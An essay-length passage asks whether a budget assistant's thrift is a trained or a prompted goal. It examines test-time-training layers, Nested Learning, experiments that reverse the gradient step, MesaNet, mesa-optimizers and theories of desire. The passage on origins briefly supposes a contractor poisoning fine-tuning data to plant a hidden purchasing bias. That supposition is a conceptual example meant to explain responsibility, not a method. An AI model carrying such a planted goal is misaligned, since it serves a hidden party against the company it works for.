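On the fourth view, no single feature separates trained goals from prompted ones. "Trained" and "prompted" mark the ends of a range, as "old" and "young" do, and the reading assistant's thrift lies somewhere between them. The case for this view draws on engineers who describe pretraining and prompting as one process running at different speeds, and on philosophers who identify a goal by what it does. Combining these ideas to explain what makes a goal trained is a reconstruction.

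### Learning problems inside learning problems

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network and its training as a set of optimisation problems, some nested inside others. Each problem has its own parameters, objective and data (its "context flow"). The paper ranks the problems by update frequency, the number of times a component changes per data point processed.

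A network with TTT layers has at least two optimization problems. The fast weights learn from the keys and values of the current text and change every few tokens, while the outer-loop parameters learn from the whole training collection and change once per batch. If the outer loop uses momentum, Behrouz and colleagues would count that as a third, because they treat momentum as a memory that learns from gradients much as fast weights learn from tokens. This memory disappears when pretraining ends, so even ordinary training includes some learning that does not last.

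An ordinary transformer in use has only the two extreme frequencies. Its MLP blocks have a frequency of zero because their weights never change. Attention has an infinite frequency because it computes a new solution at every token instead of improving an earlier one. That solution is the vector closest to all the stored values, where a value counts for more if its key matches the query better, and it equals the weighted average that attention computes. In the worked example with values 1, 1 and −1 under one key, attention would weight all three equally and return one third, whatever their order, whereas gradient descent, one token at a time, gave −0.125.

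*Nested Learning* uses "in-context learning" to mean any component's adaptation to its own data. Under this definition, pretraining is in-context learning with the entire training set as its context, and test-time training is in-context learning that stores its results in parameters. Behrouz and colleagues conclude that there is no clear boundary between training time and test time.

They support this by comparing two networks. The first is a transformer, simplified so that each MLP block is a single matrix. The second replaces that matrix with a linear attention memory whose starting values come from pretraining. Both networks multiply the output of attention by a matrix set in pretraining, but in the second network that matrix keeps changing as the network processes text. On this description, the weights that make the fine-tuned assistant thrifty differ from those that make the reading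 assistant thrifty only in how often they change.

### How Hope fills the gap between the extremes

Behrouz and colleagues compare current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember the last few moments and their lives before the condition began, but form no new long-term memories. Their proposed architecture, Hope, adds update frequencies between zero and infinity.

The first part of Hope is a modified Titans module. In Titans, the matrices that produce keys and values stay fixed after training, but Hope replaces them with small memories that change as the model reads. *VisionHOPE* (2026), a paper on image models, lists five linked memories: one stores content, two generate keys and values, and two control the learning rate and how much the module retains. What the model has read therefore affects how it learns from the next passage.

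The second part is a chain of MLP blocks called a continuum memory system. Each block collects error signals over a fixed number of tokens and then updates its weights once. For a language model, the error is the usual next-token prediction error. If an update overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still hold it.

If three blocks update every 500, 5,000 and 50,000 tokens, a spending file of 100,000 tokens changes them 200 times, 20 times and twice. If 40,000 tokens of unrelated correspondence follow, the first block changes another 80 times, the second 8 times and the third not at all. Thrift might then have faded from the fastest block but survived in the slowest. An engineer could add a block that updates every five million tokens, and another that updates once a year, which would look much like regular fine-tuning. This series has no obvious point at which prompting stops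 and training starts.

However, update frequency is a poor measure of how long a goal lasts. Attention has the highest update frequency, yet it can keep an entry for every token until the context ends. A Titans module that updates at every token can preserve a pattern for a long time if its decay stays near zero. In one version of the continuum memory system, each block also returns to its starting values when its own context ends. Anyone who describes goals as coming in degrees therefore has to consider duration separately from update frequency.

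### Goals identified by what they do

*AI Wellbeing* describes the two philosophical theories that best fit this view, dispositionalism and interpretationism. Dispositionalism includes action-based theories such as Stalnaker's. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has a desire if its behaviour makes sense as the rational pursuit of that desire. Neither theory requires a system to have any particular internal structure.

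The paper's main example is a simulated town called Smallville, whose inhabitants are language models that keep their memories and plans in text files. One inhabitant's starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers. The paper counts the party as something the agent desired, even though the goal began as a sentence in a file, because without that goal little connects the agent's many conversations.

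Both theories can distinguish the three budget assistants even when they make the same bookings, because a system's dispositions include what it would do if someone deleted its instruction or reset its fast weights. But the assistants differ here in how much interference their dispositions survive, which is a matter of degree.

Some versions of these theories allow that having a mental state at all can be a matter of degree. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that a being with only some of the dispositions typical of a belief is a borderline believer. His list includes dispositions to conscious experience, so an assistant without experiences could be at most a borderline case. Dennett avoids attributing desires to thermometers by requiring that talk of beliefs and desires explain the system better than treating it as a physical device. This requirement also allows degrees, because one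 explanation can be slightly or much better than another.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have dispositions stable enough for either theory. As evidence of stability, they cite coding agents that divide a large task into parts, test their work and revise their plans when something fails. But they also note that a small change in a prompt's wording can change a model's behaviour considerably, which they consider potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One possible reply is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the varying behaviour. All three assistants might then be thrifty for the same underlying reason.

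Goldstein and Levinstein also describe an argument by Raphaël Millière that current alignment methods create shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. They add that an agent's behaviour may reflect a mix of pretraining, fine-tuning and instructions, with no clear ranking among them. This weakens the case that the agent has desires, but it helps the view that trained and prompted goals differ only in degree, because if fine-tuned tendencies also depend on the prompt, the fine-tuned assistant is more like the prompted one.

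Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, are more confident. They observe that ChatGPT answers questions and infer that it has intentions and goals. Some of these are "persistent and deeply entrenched", such as the goal of answering helpfully, which presumably came from reinforcement learning. Others are transitory, such as winning a game against a user. When asked to choose between playing a chess position to win or to lose, ChatGPT can pick one and play accordingly. They respond to the objection that trained goals really belong to the trainers by comparing these goals to children's interests, many of which come from their parents but can still be the children's own to different degrees.

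They give the fourth view only limited support, because they treat behaviour as strong evidence of goals but deny that goals consist in behaviour. They also use a model's training history to explain how it comes to have aims. One can agree with them that lasting and temporary goals are both real and still think that trained and prompted goals differ in more than degree.

### Four properties that come in degrees

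None of these theories says what makes a goal trained, so the fourth view needs a further premise about what people want to know when they ask whether a goal is trained. Usually they want to know whether it will still be there tomorrow, whether it will affect other tasks, whether an instruction can switch it off, and what happens when it conflicts with something else the system is trying to do. On this view, "trained" is an abbreviation for four properties:

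- Duration is how long the goal lasts without anyone restating it.
- Reach is the range of situations in which the goal affects what the system does. Thrift that covers flights, paper and repairs has more reach than thrift that covers only flights.
- Resistance is how well the goal holds up against contrary instructions, such as a request to ignore the price.
- Integration is how far the goal works together with the system's other goals. A well-integrated thrifty assistant pays more for a flight when the cheap one would miss the meeting.

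The table scores the three assistants from 0 to 3 on each property. The scores are estimates based on how the assistants work, not measurements. The reading assistant's scores apply only if it acquires the goal.

| Property | Prompted assistant | Reading assistant | Fine-tuned assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Reach | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Resistance | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integration | 2 | 1 | 2 |
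| Total | 7 | 5 | 9 |

Only the fine-tuned assistant's goal of keeping spending low persists after the session. The prompted assistant's goal has the widest reach because "keep spending low" applies to any purchase, including kinds absent from the files and training sets. The other two assistants learned from particular purchases and may not extend the pattern to others, such as software licences.

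One sentence made the prompted assistant thrifty, and a later sentence can cancel it. The reading assistant is probably no harder to redirect. A request to ignore the price would be in its attention window while the file was not, and further updates would start to encode the request in its weights as well. Fine-tuning on thousands of decisions should make thrift somewhat harder to override, but Millière's argument is a reason not to consider it fully robust.

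On integration, the prompted assistant can weigh an explicit instruction against the time of the meeting, and developers can include such conflicts in fine-tuning. The reading assistant has only the invoices, which may show what the company paid but not what it gave up to save money.

The totals are awkward for the view because, when every factor counts equally, the prompted goal scores as more trained than the one that gradient descent wrote into the model's weights. Counting duration three times would not change the order, because the prompted and reading assistants score the same on duration. Someone could give the reading assistant extra credit for keeping its goal after the file leaves the attention window, but that would count where the goal is stored, which the view is supposed to ignore.

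A better response is to stop combining the four scores into a total. Two goals can differ in four ways without either being more trained overall, just as two cities can differ in area, population and wealth without either being bigger in every sense. The list of scores then replaces the word "trained". From the list, the company can see that it needs to watch the reading assistant for the rest of this session and the fine-tuned one in every session. However, this response gives up the view's original claim that "trained" and "prompted" are the two ends of a single scale.

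### Whether shared mathematics makes one kind of thing

Critics of *Nested Learning* can argue that two processes may fit the same mathematical description and still be different kinds of thing. A weight bouncing on a spring and a current oscillating in a circuit, for example, can obey the same equation. Attention is especially easy to describe as optimisation because it computes a weighted average, and every average minimises a sum of squared distances. By that standard, a clerk calculating the mean price of last year's flights is also solving an optimisation problem. If the framework fits pretraining, prompting and the clerk's calculation, it cannot show that any two of them are the same in a way that matters for goals.

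The best reply relies on what engineers can build rather than on the equations. Engineers can turn a frozen model into one that learns from everything it reads by small steps, whereas no gradual adjustment turns a spring into a circuit. Behrouz and colleagues propose filling Hope's blocks with weights from an ordinary pretrained model and letting them learn from there. With an inner learning rate of zero, the blocks behave exactly as they did in the original model. With a slightly higher rate, each text changes them a little. Engineers can also lengthen the interval between updates or stop resetting the blocks.

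This answers the objection for the reading and fine-tuned assistants, because both store their thrift in weights. It works less well for the prompted assistant, because attention keeps a separate entry for each token, and no choice of learning rate or interval turns a block of weights into such a list. The four properties can still be compared across the two mechanisms, but the mathematics provides only an analogy here.

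### A real difference at the ends

A critic can accept every intermediate case that Hope makes possible and still insist that a goal in a frozen model's weights and a goal in one user's prompt are different kinds of thing. The ends of a continuous range can be very different, as noon and midnight are even though dusk has no exact beginning.

*Nested Learning* itself suggests what the difference might be. Behrouz and colleagues attribute the distinction between training and test time to a lack of knowledge transfer from fast levels to slow ones, both in ordinary transformers and in test-time training as normally used. This transfer seems either to happen or not, and it does not happen in the reading assistant. The framework, which seemed to remove the boundary, would then group the reading assistant with the prompted one.

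Defenders of this view can agree that the two extremes differ greatly and claim only that no further fact settles the cases in between. Transfer can also be partial. A slow block might learn the general habit of choosing cheap bids but not the exceptions, or learn the habit so weakly that it affects only one booking in twenty. This defense is reasonable for systems like Hope. But most current models have only the two extreme update frequencies and reset everything between sessions, so for them the ordinary distinction between trained and prompted goals leaves out very little.

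### Origin and responsibility

The four properties describe what a goal does now but not where it came from. Two fine-tuned assistants might both refuse to buy from small suppliers, one because the developer chose this policy and the other because a dishonest contractor added altered purchasing records to the training data. The assistants could have identical weights, and therefore identical scores on the four properties, but the company would hold different people responsible. If origin matters this much, a description of goals that omits it seems incomplete.

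But the example also helps the defender of this view. Both goals are trained in the ordinary sense of the word, so calling them trained does not identify who is to blame either. A developer who hides the same policy in a prompt at the start of every session is just as responsible for it as one who fine-tunes it into the weights. Responsibility depends on who introduced the goal, what they knew and whether they could have prevented it. These factors can differ between two trained goals, and they can be the same for a trained goal and a prompted one.

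Someone who holds the graded view can therefore treat responsibility as a separate question, but answering it will require evidence that the four scores do not contain. For the reading assistant, an investigator would need a record of every document the model had read since its last reset.

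## Whether gradient descent does the work in these layers

Networks with key-value layers performed about as well when Liu and colleagues trained them with updates that increased the error. Defenders of the learning-rule view have to explain this result. Liu and colleagues' analysis does not apply to end-to-end test-time training, which the reading assistant uses, so the argument here requires a version of the assistant built from key-value layers.

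### Reversed steps and missing queries

Engineers usually describe a key-value layer as a memory, in which the inner loop stores values under keys and queries retrieve them. If so, a lower inner loss means a more accurate record, which should help the network. Liu and colleagues tested this on three systems: a 760-million-parameter language model, a model that draws a scene from new viewpoints, and an image classifier called ViTTT. The first two use LaCT, the large-chunk method.

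Liu and colleagues took trained networks and increased only the number of gradient steps per update. The inner loss fell, but the language model and the viewpoint model both got steadily worse. This is weaker evidence against the memory description than it seems, because the rest of each network had learned to work with fast weights after a single step, and extra steps produced weights unlike any that occurred in training. Liu and colleagues explain the decline in much the same way.

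They then trained new networks from scratch, using gradient ascent instead of gradient descent in the inner step. In other networks, they used the key as both key and query.

| Version | Language model (perplexity, lower is better) | New viewpoints (decibels, higher is better) | Image classifier (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
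| Key used as query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

When the step was reversed, the language model and the classifier did slightly better and the viewpoint model slightly worse. Using the key as the query also made little difference. Liu and colleagues found this surprising because in ordinary attention each token would then match itself best, and the layer would mostly return what that token had just supplied. They did not try this in a standard linear-attention network, so it is hard to say how unusual the result is. A layer that looks up a token's own key can still retrieve what earlier tokens stored under similar keys.

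They also plotted the queries and keys of the viewpoint model and found that the two form largely separate groups. The small model therefore trains on keys but produces its outputs from queries that are mostly unlike those keys, which would work poorly for looking things up. They conclude that the inner loop is a complicated way of computing linear attention, and that these layers do not store and retrieve information.

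### How the output becomes linear attention

The derivation starts by splitting the small model into two parts, f(x) = φ(x)W. W is its last matrix, and φ stands for all the layers before it. After a gradient step on a key k, the chain rule gives the new last matrix:

W_(t+1) = W_t + φ_t(k)ᵀg_t, where g_t = −η ∂ℓ/∂f_t(k)

The derivative measures how the loss changes with the small model's output, so g_t is the direction in which the step pushes that output. The subscript on φ is there because the earlier layers change too. When the updated model receives a query q, it returns:

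o = φ_(t+1)(q)(W_t + φ_t(k)ᵀg_t)

Each further token adds another product to the bracket. With q̂ for φ_(t+1)(q), k̂ for each φ_i(k_i), v̂ for each g_i, and S_0 for the starting matrix, the output after many tokens is:

o = q̂(S_0 + Σ k̂ᵀv̂)

Multiplying out the bracket shows why this is a form of attention. Each q̂k̂ᵀ is a number that measures how well the query matches one earlier key. The output is a fixed part, q̂S_0, plus a sum of the vectors v̂, each weighted by its match. Ordinary attention also converts the matches into positive weights that add to one, a step that linear attention leaves out. Adding momentum to the inner loop changes only v̂, scaling it according to how long each gradient keeps contributing.

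LaCT, ViTTT and the in-place method of Feng and colleagues all use a dot-product loss, −⟨f(k), v⟩. Its derivative with respect to the output is −v, so v̂ is ηv, whatever the memory already returns for that key. If the small model is a single matrix, the layer just adds the new value to what the matrix already holds.

### When a reversed step changes nothing

Replacing gradient descent with ascent changes v̂ from ηv to −ηv. The value v is θ_V x, where the outer loop sets θ_V. If training arrives at −θ_V instead, the two minus signs cancel and the network computes the same output as with descent. Training may not find exactly that solution, but it is no harder to find than the original one.

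Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, proves a related result for dot-product losses and small models whose last layer is linear and has no bias. For every network that uses gradient ascent, there is one that uses gradient descent and gives the same outputs. Negating the starting weights of the small model's last layer and the matrix that multiplies the layer's output turns the first network into the second.

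Suppose the company buys two key-value assistants related in this way. They respond identically to every input, so after reading the same file, both book the same flight to Madrid. A strict form of the learning-rule view implies, implausibly, that only one has a trained goal, because the other's updates raised the inner loss throughout. A defender can reply that gradient ascent on a loss is gradient descent on its negative, so both assistants are trained. But then whether a system performs gradient descent depends on which loss an engineer chooses to write down.

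With a squared-error loss, however, the sign of the step matters. In the worked example with values 1, 1 and −1 under the key (1, 0), the error-correcting rule multiplies the old weight by 0.5 and adds half of the new value. If the step is reversed and the outer loop negates the values to compensate, the new value is still added with the right sign, but the old weight is multiplied by 1.5. The table compares both versions with the additive rule, W + 0.5vk.

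| Value | Additive rule | Error-correcting rule | Error-correcting rule, reversed, with negated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.125 | 1.375 |

In the last column, the weight keeps growing even after the contradiction because each step enlarges the existing weight. Hu trained a small classifier with a squared-error inner loop, using either gradient descent or gradient ascent. Over three runs, descent averaged 79.5 per cent accuracy and ascent 70.4 per cent, on an eight-class task where guessing would give 12.5 per cent. The direction of the step mattered, but the outer loop still made ascent useful.

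Reversing the gradient step in an already trained network does far more damage. Hu did this to a released TTT-Linear model with 760 million parameters, and its perplexity on *War and Peace* rose from 12.77 to about 2,596. Freezing the fast weights raised it only to 54, so updates in the wrong direction were much worse than none. The trained network depends on the kind of update it was trained with, but this doesn't rule out another network learning to use the opposite kind.

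The ascent experiments refute the claim that these layers work because each update lowers the loss their designers specified. They do not show that the inner loop does nothing, because the sign of the step is a convention for a dot-product loss.

### From LaCT to linear attention in six steps

Liu and colleagues simplified the LaCT language model until only standard linear attention remained, to find out which parts of the inner loop matter. Each row of the table includes all the changes above it.

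| Change | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None (original LaCT) | 16.43 |
| Update only the last matrix of the small model | 15.93 |
| Remove weight normalisation | 16.31 |
| Replace the small network with a single matrix | 16.23 |
| Remove learned step sizes for each token | 16.12 |
| Remove momentum | 15.97 |
| Remove orthogonalisation of the updates | 16.80 |

The best version updates only the last matrix and keeps φ fixed during inference, so each token's query and key don't depend on earlier updates. In the original, φ changes with every update, which makes q̂ and k̂ depend on the earlier text. The term "linear attention" fits such a layer only loosely, and Liu and colleagues show that the layer cannot use the parallel calculation that makes linear attention fast. However, updating φ during inference made this model's predictions slightly worse.

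The fully reduced version trails the best one by 0.87 and the original by 0.37. It gives the actual next token about 5 per cent less probability than the best version does, and about 2 per cent less than the original. Almost all of the decline came with the final change, which removed orthogonalisation. This technique, which LaCT takes from the optimiser Muon, evens out the strength of an update across directions. At least one training technique was therefore useful, though it does not determine whether the update performs descent or ascent.

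The derivation behind these results requires a linear last layer without a bias, and the experiments cover only two designs, both with dot-product losses. Liu and colleagues expect the same results from Titans, which meets the conditions of their theorems, but have not tested it. Titans and the original TTT layers use squared error, for which changing the sign of the values cannot undo a reversed step. Hu examined the code behind the ViTTT figure and found that its ascent option reverses the updates in only one part of the small model, while the other part, a convolution, is still updated by gradient descent.

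### Ordinary training in the same form

Someone who thinks the reading assistant's thrift is only prompted might say the derivation supports their view. If a key-value layer is a kind of attention, what it picks up from a file seems to be the same kind of thing as what a model picks up from its prompt.

The difficulty is that ordinary training has the same form. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, develop a result from the 1960s about linear layers, which make up most of a typical network. Gradient descent changes such a layer by adding, for each training example, the product of an error signal e_i and the input x_i. The layer's response to a new input x is therefore:

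Wx = W_0x + Σ (x_i · x)e_i

When a linear layer trained by gradient descent receives a new input, its output is the output it would have given before training plus a sum of stored error signals, each weighted by how closely its training input resembles the new one. Irie and colleagues computed these weights for small image classifiers and language models to see which training examples contributed most to a given output.

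Under the formula, each linear layer of the fine-tuned assistant can be described as attending to thousands of past purchasing decisions whenever a request arrives. Yet nobody would conclude from this that the assistant's thrift is merely prompted. A defender of the learning-rule view can therefore accept the whole derivation by Liu and colleagues and still hold that the fast weights are trained.

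The remaining difference is that e_i in ordinary training is an error signal, which shrinks as the network's outputs improve, whereas the corresponding vector in a single-matrix layer with a dot-product loss is the value itself. The value stays the same size however accurate the memory's output already is.

### A loss for every update

An additive update still counts as gradient descent on the dot-product loss, but any update at all can earn the same label. Let ΔW be a change to the weights, from whatever source, and define a loss:

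ℓ(W) = −⟨W, ΔW⟩

The brackets mean multiplying the matching entries of the two matrices and adding the results. With ΔW treated as a constant, the gradient of this loss is −ΔW, so one descent step of size 1 takes W to W + ΔW. For the additive rule in the example, ΔW is 0.5vk, and the formula gives half the usual dot-product loss. If an engineer manually changes a weight w from 0.5 to 3, the formula gives −2.5w. It also gives a loss for random noise added to the weights and for every step of gradient ascent.

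The recipe works because it constructs the loss after the update is known. A defender can rule this out by requiring one loss formula, fixed in advance, for every token. This requirement excludes the engineer's typing but allows the dot-product loss, which is an odd measure of error because it keeps falling after the answer has overshot. In the example, a third exposure to the value 1 would lower the loss again while moving the weight from the correct 1.0 to 1.5.

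In *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) study rules that reduce a loss over some period, even if individual steps sometimes increase it. They prove that such a rule can be written as natural gradient descent if the steps are small enough and the loss is smooth. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a suitable matrix before each step. The matrix changes how distance between two sets of weights is measured, and therefore which direction is steepest. As long as a rule's direction leads downhill to some degree, it is the steepest under some measure of distance. For example, this can be true of a rule that changes two weights equally, even if the loss falls fastest along the first.

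Under this result, the label still excludes random changes that do not improve anything, but only because it requires the loss to go down. A defender who accepts natural gradient descent has returned to the wider definition of training as any procedure that changes weights to reduce a measured error, and no longer needs to mention gradients.

Evolution strategies also show that a goal can count as trained without backpropagation. These methods add small random changes to a network's weights, score each altered copy, and shift the weights towards the changes that scored well. Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used one in 2017 to train networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. The average shift approximates a gradient. In the worked example, the weight starts at 0 and the first value is 1. Trying 0.1 gives a squared error of 0.81, and trying −0.1 gives 1.21. Dividing the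 difference by the distance between the two trials gives a slope of −2, the same gradient that calculus gave for the first exposure. With millions of weights, the estimate is much rougher and takes many trials, but the finished network's behaviour is as much a product of training as any other's.

### Whether the updates need to correct errors

It may be better to distinguish updates that correct the weights from updates that only add to them. On this version of the learning-rule view, an update counts as training only if it depends on how wrong the current weights are. Pretraining qualifies because its gradient for a token shrinks as the network's probability for that token approaches one. Titans and the delta-rule layers in models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro also qualify. Plain linear attention does not, and neither does the in-place method of Feng and colleagues, whose gradient contains no error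 term.

Error correction could affect which goal an assistant ends up with. Suppose ten invoices favour the cheaper bid (represented by 1), and then, after a change in company policy, ten favour the more expensive one (−1). Under the additive rule, the learned value rises to 5 and returns to 0, which leaves no preference. Under the error-correcting rule, it ends very close to −1, in line with the new policy.

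That contrast depends on large steps. In the TTT-Linear model with 760 million parameters, Hu measured a quantity that, under the plain error-correcting rule, would be the share of the remaining error that each write removes. Its typical value ranged from about 0.1 to 4 per cent across layers. At 1 per cent, ten invoices on each side would leave the weight at −0.009, close to the additive result, and a hundred on each side would leave it at −0.40. These figures describe only the plain rule, because the released model's layers also normalise their outputs.

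Comparisons between trained networks have given mixed results. In *Modular TTT*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained language models that were identical except for the inner loss, which was either squared error or the dot product. At 160 million parameters, the prediction loss was 3.0380 with squared error and 3.0383 with the dot product. At 410 million, it was 2.7949 and 2.7938, respectively. Adding a simple form of forgetting had a larger effect, lowering the smaller squared-error model's prediction loss from 3.2005 to 3.0380. Forgetting also favours recent values over old ones, so it may partly replace correction.

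The models updated in chunks of 256 tokens. Within a chunk, a squared-error layer that starts from zero behaves like an additive one, as in the mini-batch version of the worked example. Correction could happen only between chunks, which may be another reason the two losses gave such similar results. The choice of inner loss can still hurt performance. A loss that passed on only the sign of each error, not its size, raised the smaller model's prediction loss to 3.2665.

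*DeltaTTT* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which taking earlier writes into account seemed to hurt. The paper compares two LaCT-style language models with about half a billion parameters each. The first computed each chunk's gradient at the current fast weights. The second computed every gradient at the starting weights, before any writes, and added up the results. On a task that involved finding a fact hidden in a long text, the first model scored 28.3 per cent and the second scored 37.9 per cent.

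The model that ignored earlier writes did better on only one of the three tests behind the averages, the one where scores were highest, with 90.9 per cent against 44.9. It did worse on the other two, with 15.8 against 28.1 and 7.0 against 11.8. Li and colleagues suspected that a two-layer memory is hard to train in a single pass over the text. When they gave each layer its own target and its own error-correcting rule, the average rose to 50.5 per cent, so correction did help once the memory could make good use of it.

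Hu tested correction more directly in trained TTT-Linear models by removing from each update the part that comes from the memory's own current answer. This raised perplexity on *War and Peace* by about 3 per cent, whereas freezing the fast weights more than quadrupled it. Freezing did far less harm in the model of Cai and colleagues, which could rely on attention instead. On this text, Hu's results show that the network depended heavily on writing to its memory and only slightly on correcting it. The test was imperfect because normalisation made the remaining updates depend on the old weights too, and because a novel contains few reversals of policy that would require correction.

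A defender can still require that the update correct an error, and this requirement is better motivated than one based on the size of the update. Its drawback is that it separates networks that hardly differ in practice. Two of the models that Tang and colleagues trained predict text almost equally well, and the same file might make both thrifty, but only the one that uses squared error would count as having a trained goal.

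### Solving the inner problem outright

Other designs do the opposite and make the inner loop fit its data as well as possible. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer that, each time it produces an output, finds the matrix with the lowest total squared error over everything it has read so far, subject to a penalty on large weights and some gradual forgetting. Instead of taking one gradient step per token, the layer finds this matrix with the conjugate gradient method, a standard way of solving large sets of linear equations in a series of steps.

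Without the penalty and the forgetting, the weight in the worked example would be 1 after each of the first two exposures and one third after the contradiction. The optimum is the average of the values, which ordinary attention also returned in this example.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained MesaNets with 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion parameters. At every size, the MesaNet predicted text better than the other recurrent models they tested, including DeltaNet and Mamba2, but it was worse than transformers at recalling details from the context. The improvement required more computation for each output.

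This complicates the first experiment by Liu and colleagues, who added inner steps to networks trained with one step and found that performance worsened as the inner loss fell. In a MesaNet, the outer loop trains the rest of the network together with a nearly perfect inner solution, and a closer fit goes with better predictions. The inner loss can therefore measure something useful if the network has learned to use the result.

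The MesaNet also makes it harder to say where the training happens. Between tokens, the layer stores two running sums, one of values multiplied by keys and one of keys multiplied by themselves, and updates both by plain addition. In the example, these sums are 1 and 3 after the last token, and the layer divides one by the other when a query arrives. The layer optimises only when it reads from its memory, and with no solving steps it is ordinary linear attention with forgetting.

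If a MesaNet assistant learned thrift from the company's file, that thrift could count as a trained goal only under the wider definition, as with the regression method of Ouyang and colleagues. But the solved matrix exists only while the model is calculating an output, so the assistant would acquire its trained goal again for every token.

### Gradient descent that nobody built in

Ordinary transformers can also learn to perform gradient descent without a built-in inner loop. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences from simulated physical systems. Each item was a list of numbers, and a hidden rule produced each list from the one before. To predict well, a transformer had to estimate the rule from the items it had already received.

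In the simplest case, a single layer of linear attention, the trained network's predictions almost exactly matched those of a linear model after one step of gradient descent on the sequence so far, and the match was also visible in the layer's weights. The evidence for deeper networks is less direct. Standard transformers with seven attention layers improved with longer sequences in almost the same way as seven steps of a more elaborate optimiser, and simple decoders could extract increasingly accurate predictions from successive layers.

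Researchers call this kind of learned procedure a mesa-optimizer, because training produces an optimizer inside the model. In these experiments its objective was to reduce prediction error on the sequence, so it did not have a goal in the way a thrifty assistant does. The tasks were also artificial, so the experiments do not show how much of a large language model's use of its prompt works this way.

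Even so, the finding is a problem for the view that running gradient descent is enough to make a goal trained. If a frozen transformer runs gradient descent in its activations while it reads "keep spending low", the prompted assistant's thrift might be trained. A defender of the view can answer that the result of the descent must end up in weights, but whether it does can depend on how a layer stores its inputs. A linear-attention layer can keep a list of every key and value it has received, or it can add them into one matrix and discard the list. The outputs are the same apart from rounding, but only the matrix resembles fast weights.

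### Adapting with and without weight changes

Von Oswald and colleagues note that their single-layer network had learned a version of model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017. In MAML, an outer loop searches for starting weights from which one or a few gradient steps greatly improve performance on a new task. The method also applies to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. For example, a simulated robot can start from weights that suit running in general and learn within a few gradient steps whether the current task rewards running forwards or backwards.

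Yan Duan and colleagues proposed an alternative called RL² in 2016. They trained a recurrent network that receives its last action and reward along with each new observation. On a new task, the network's weights stay fixed, and it stores everything it learns about the task in its hidden state, which carries over from one attempt to the next. In the outer loop, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the weights, and the network's recurrent activity comes to work as a second, faster reinforcement learning algorithm.

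Suppose a company trains one purchasing agent with MAML and another with RL², then puts both in an unfamiliar marketplace where low spending earns the reward. After several attempts, both agents compare prices and choose the cheaper seller. The MAML agent has changed its weights through gradient steps, while the RL² agent has changed only its activations. Under the usual form of the learning-rule view, thrift is a trained goal for the MAML agent but not for the RL² agent.

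This distinction is strange, since both agents became thrifty through the success and failure of their own purchases, and resetting either to its starting state would erase what it learned. The second agent may even respond to each reward sooner, because it can adapt without finishing a batch of attempts.

A defender can extend the wider definition to cover any lasting change of state that reduces a measured error. The RL² agent's thrift then counts as trained, but so does much of what language models learn from examples in a prompt, and the view no longer separates trained goals from prompted ones as intended. If the defender instead keeps the requirement that weights change, the two agents differ in where they store the result. The defender must then explain why the location matters when both are reset before the next task.

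## Whether learning during inference can produce a goal or only a record of one

The MAML and RL² agents both became thrifty because they were rewarded for cheap purchases. The reading assistant received no reward and only reduced its errors on a company's file. Its fast weights might therefore hold a goal, or just the information that the company has one. Which is more likely depends partly on whether the inner loop's loss measures how well a layer matches values to keys, how well the network predicts the next token, or how well its answers score.

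### A record, a tendency and a standard

After the assistant reads the file, its fast weights could hold a record that the company wants low spending, or a tendency to produce text or actions that keep spending low. They could also hold a standard by which the assistant judges its results, so that it treats an expensive trip as a failure and tries again. A record alone does not meet the working definition of a goal, because it does not steer behavior. A tendency meets it if it persists across varied circumstances. A standard is more than the definition requires, but an assistant that has one can notice when its usual methods stop saving money.

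A record is the easiest to test for. An engineer waits until the file has left the attention window, asks the assistant how the company feels about cost, then resets the fast weights and asks again. If only the first answer is right, the fast weights held the information. *Mem-TTT* (2026) reports a similar test, in which a robot controller's fast weights had to pick out stored content from a set of candidates. They could not do this when the inner step size was zero, so the content must have come from updates made during use. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) uses a memory divided into numbered slots. When the model began to repeat a code number from earlier in a text, some of the slots it read from held the sentence containing that number.

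Cheap bookings alone do not show that the assistant has learned a general tendency to economise, because a record of the client's preferences combined with an older goal of serving customers would also produce them. To tell the two apart, the engineer can keep the fast weights and request a trip for a different client, whose preferences the file never mentions. An assistant with the general tendency will probably economise for the new client too, while one that relies on a record has no reason to.

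To test whether the assistant has learned a standard for judging results, the engineer needs a case where its choice turns out badly. Suppose the assistant books the lowest fare, and the airline then adds a baggage fee that makes the trip more expensive than a rival's. An assistant that has only learned to pick the lower figure, as the company did in its invoices, will keep the booking, while one that judges results by their cost will cancel and rebook. If resetting the fast weights removes this second behaviour, the standard was stored in them.

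A system can also keep the record, the tendency to act on it, and the standard in different places. For example, the record might be in the fast weights, the tendency in the frozen weights, and the standard in a separate program.

### Local targets in key-value layers

Tandon and colleagues describe each key-value layer as an independent unit with its own inner loss and weights, so a network with 24 such layers reduces 24 separate errors as it reads. The outer loop has already determined how each layer computes its target. When the reading assistant reaches the words "we accepted the lower bid", one layer might learn to connect a supplier with a price, and another to connect "accepted" with whatever followed it. All 24 errors could fall while the assistant kept booking business class.

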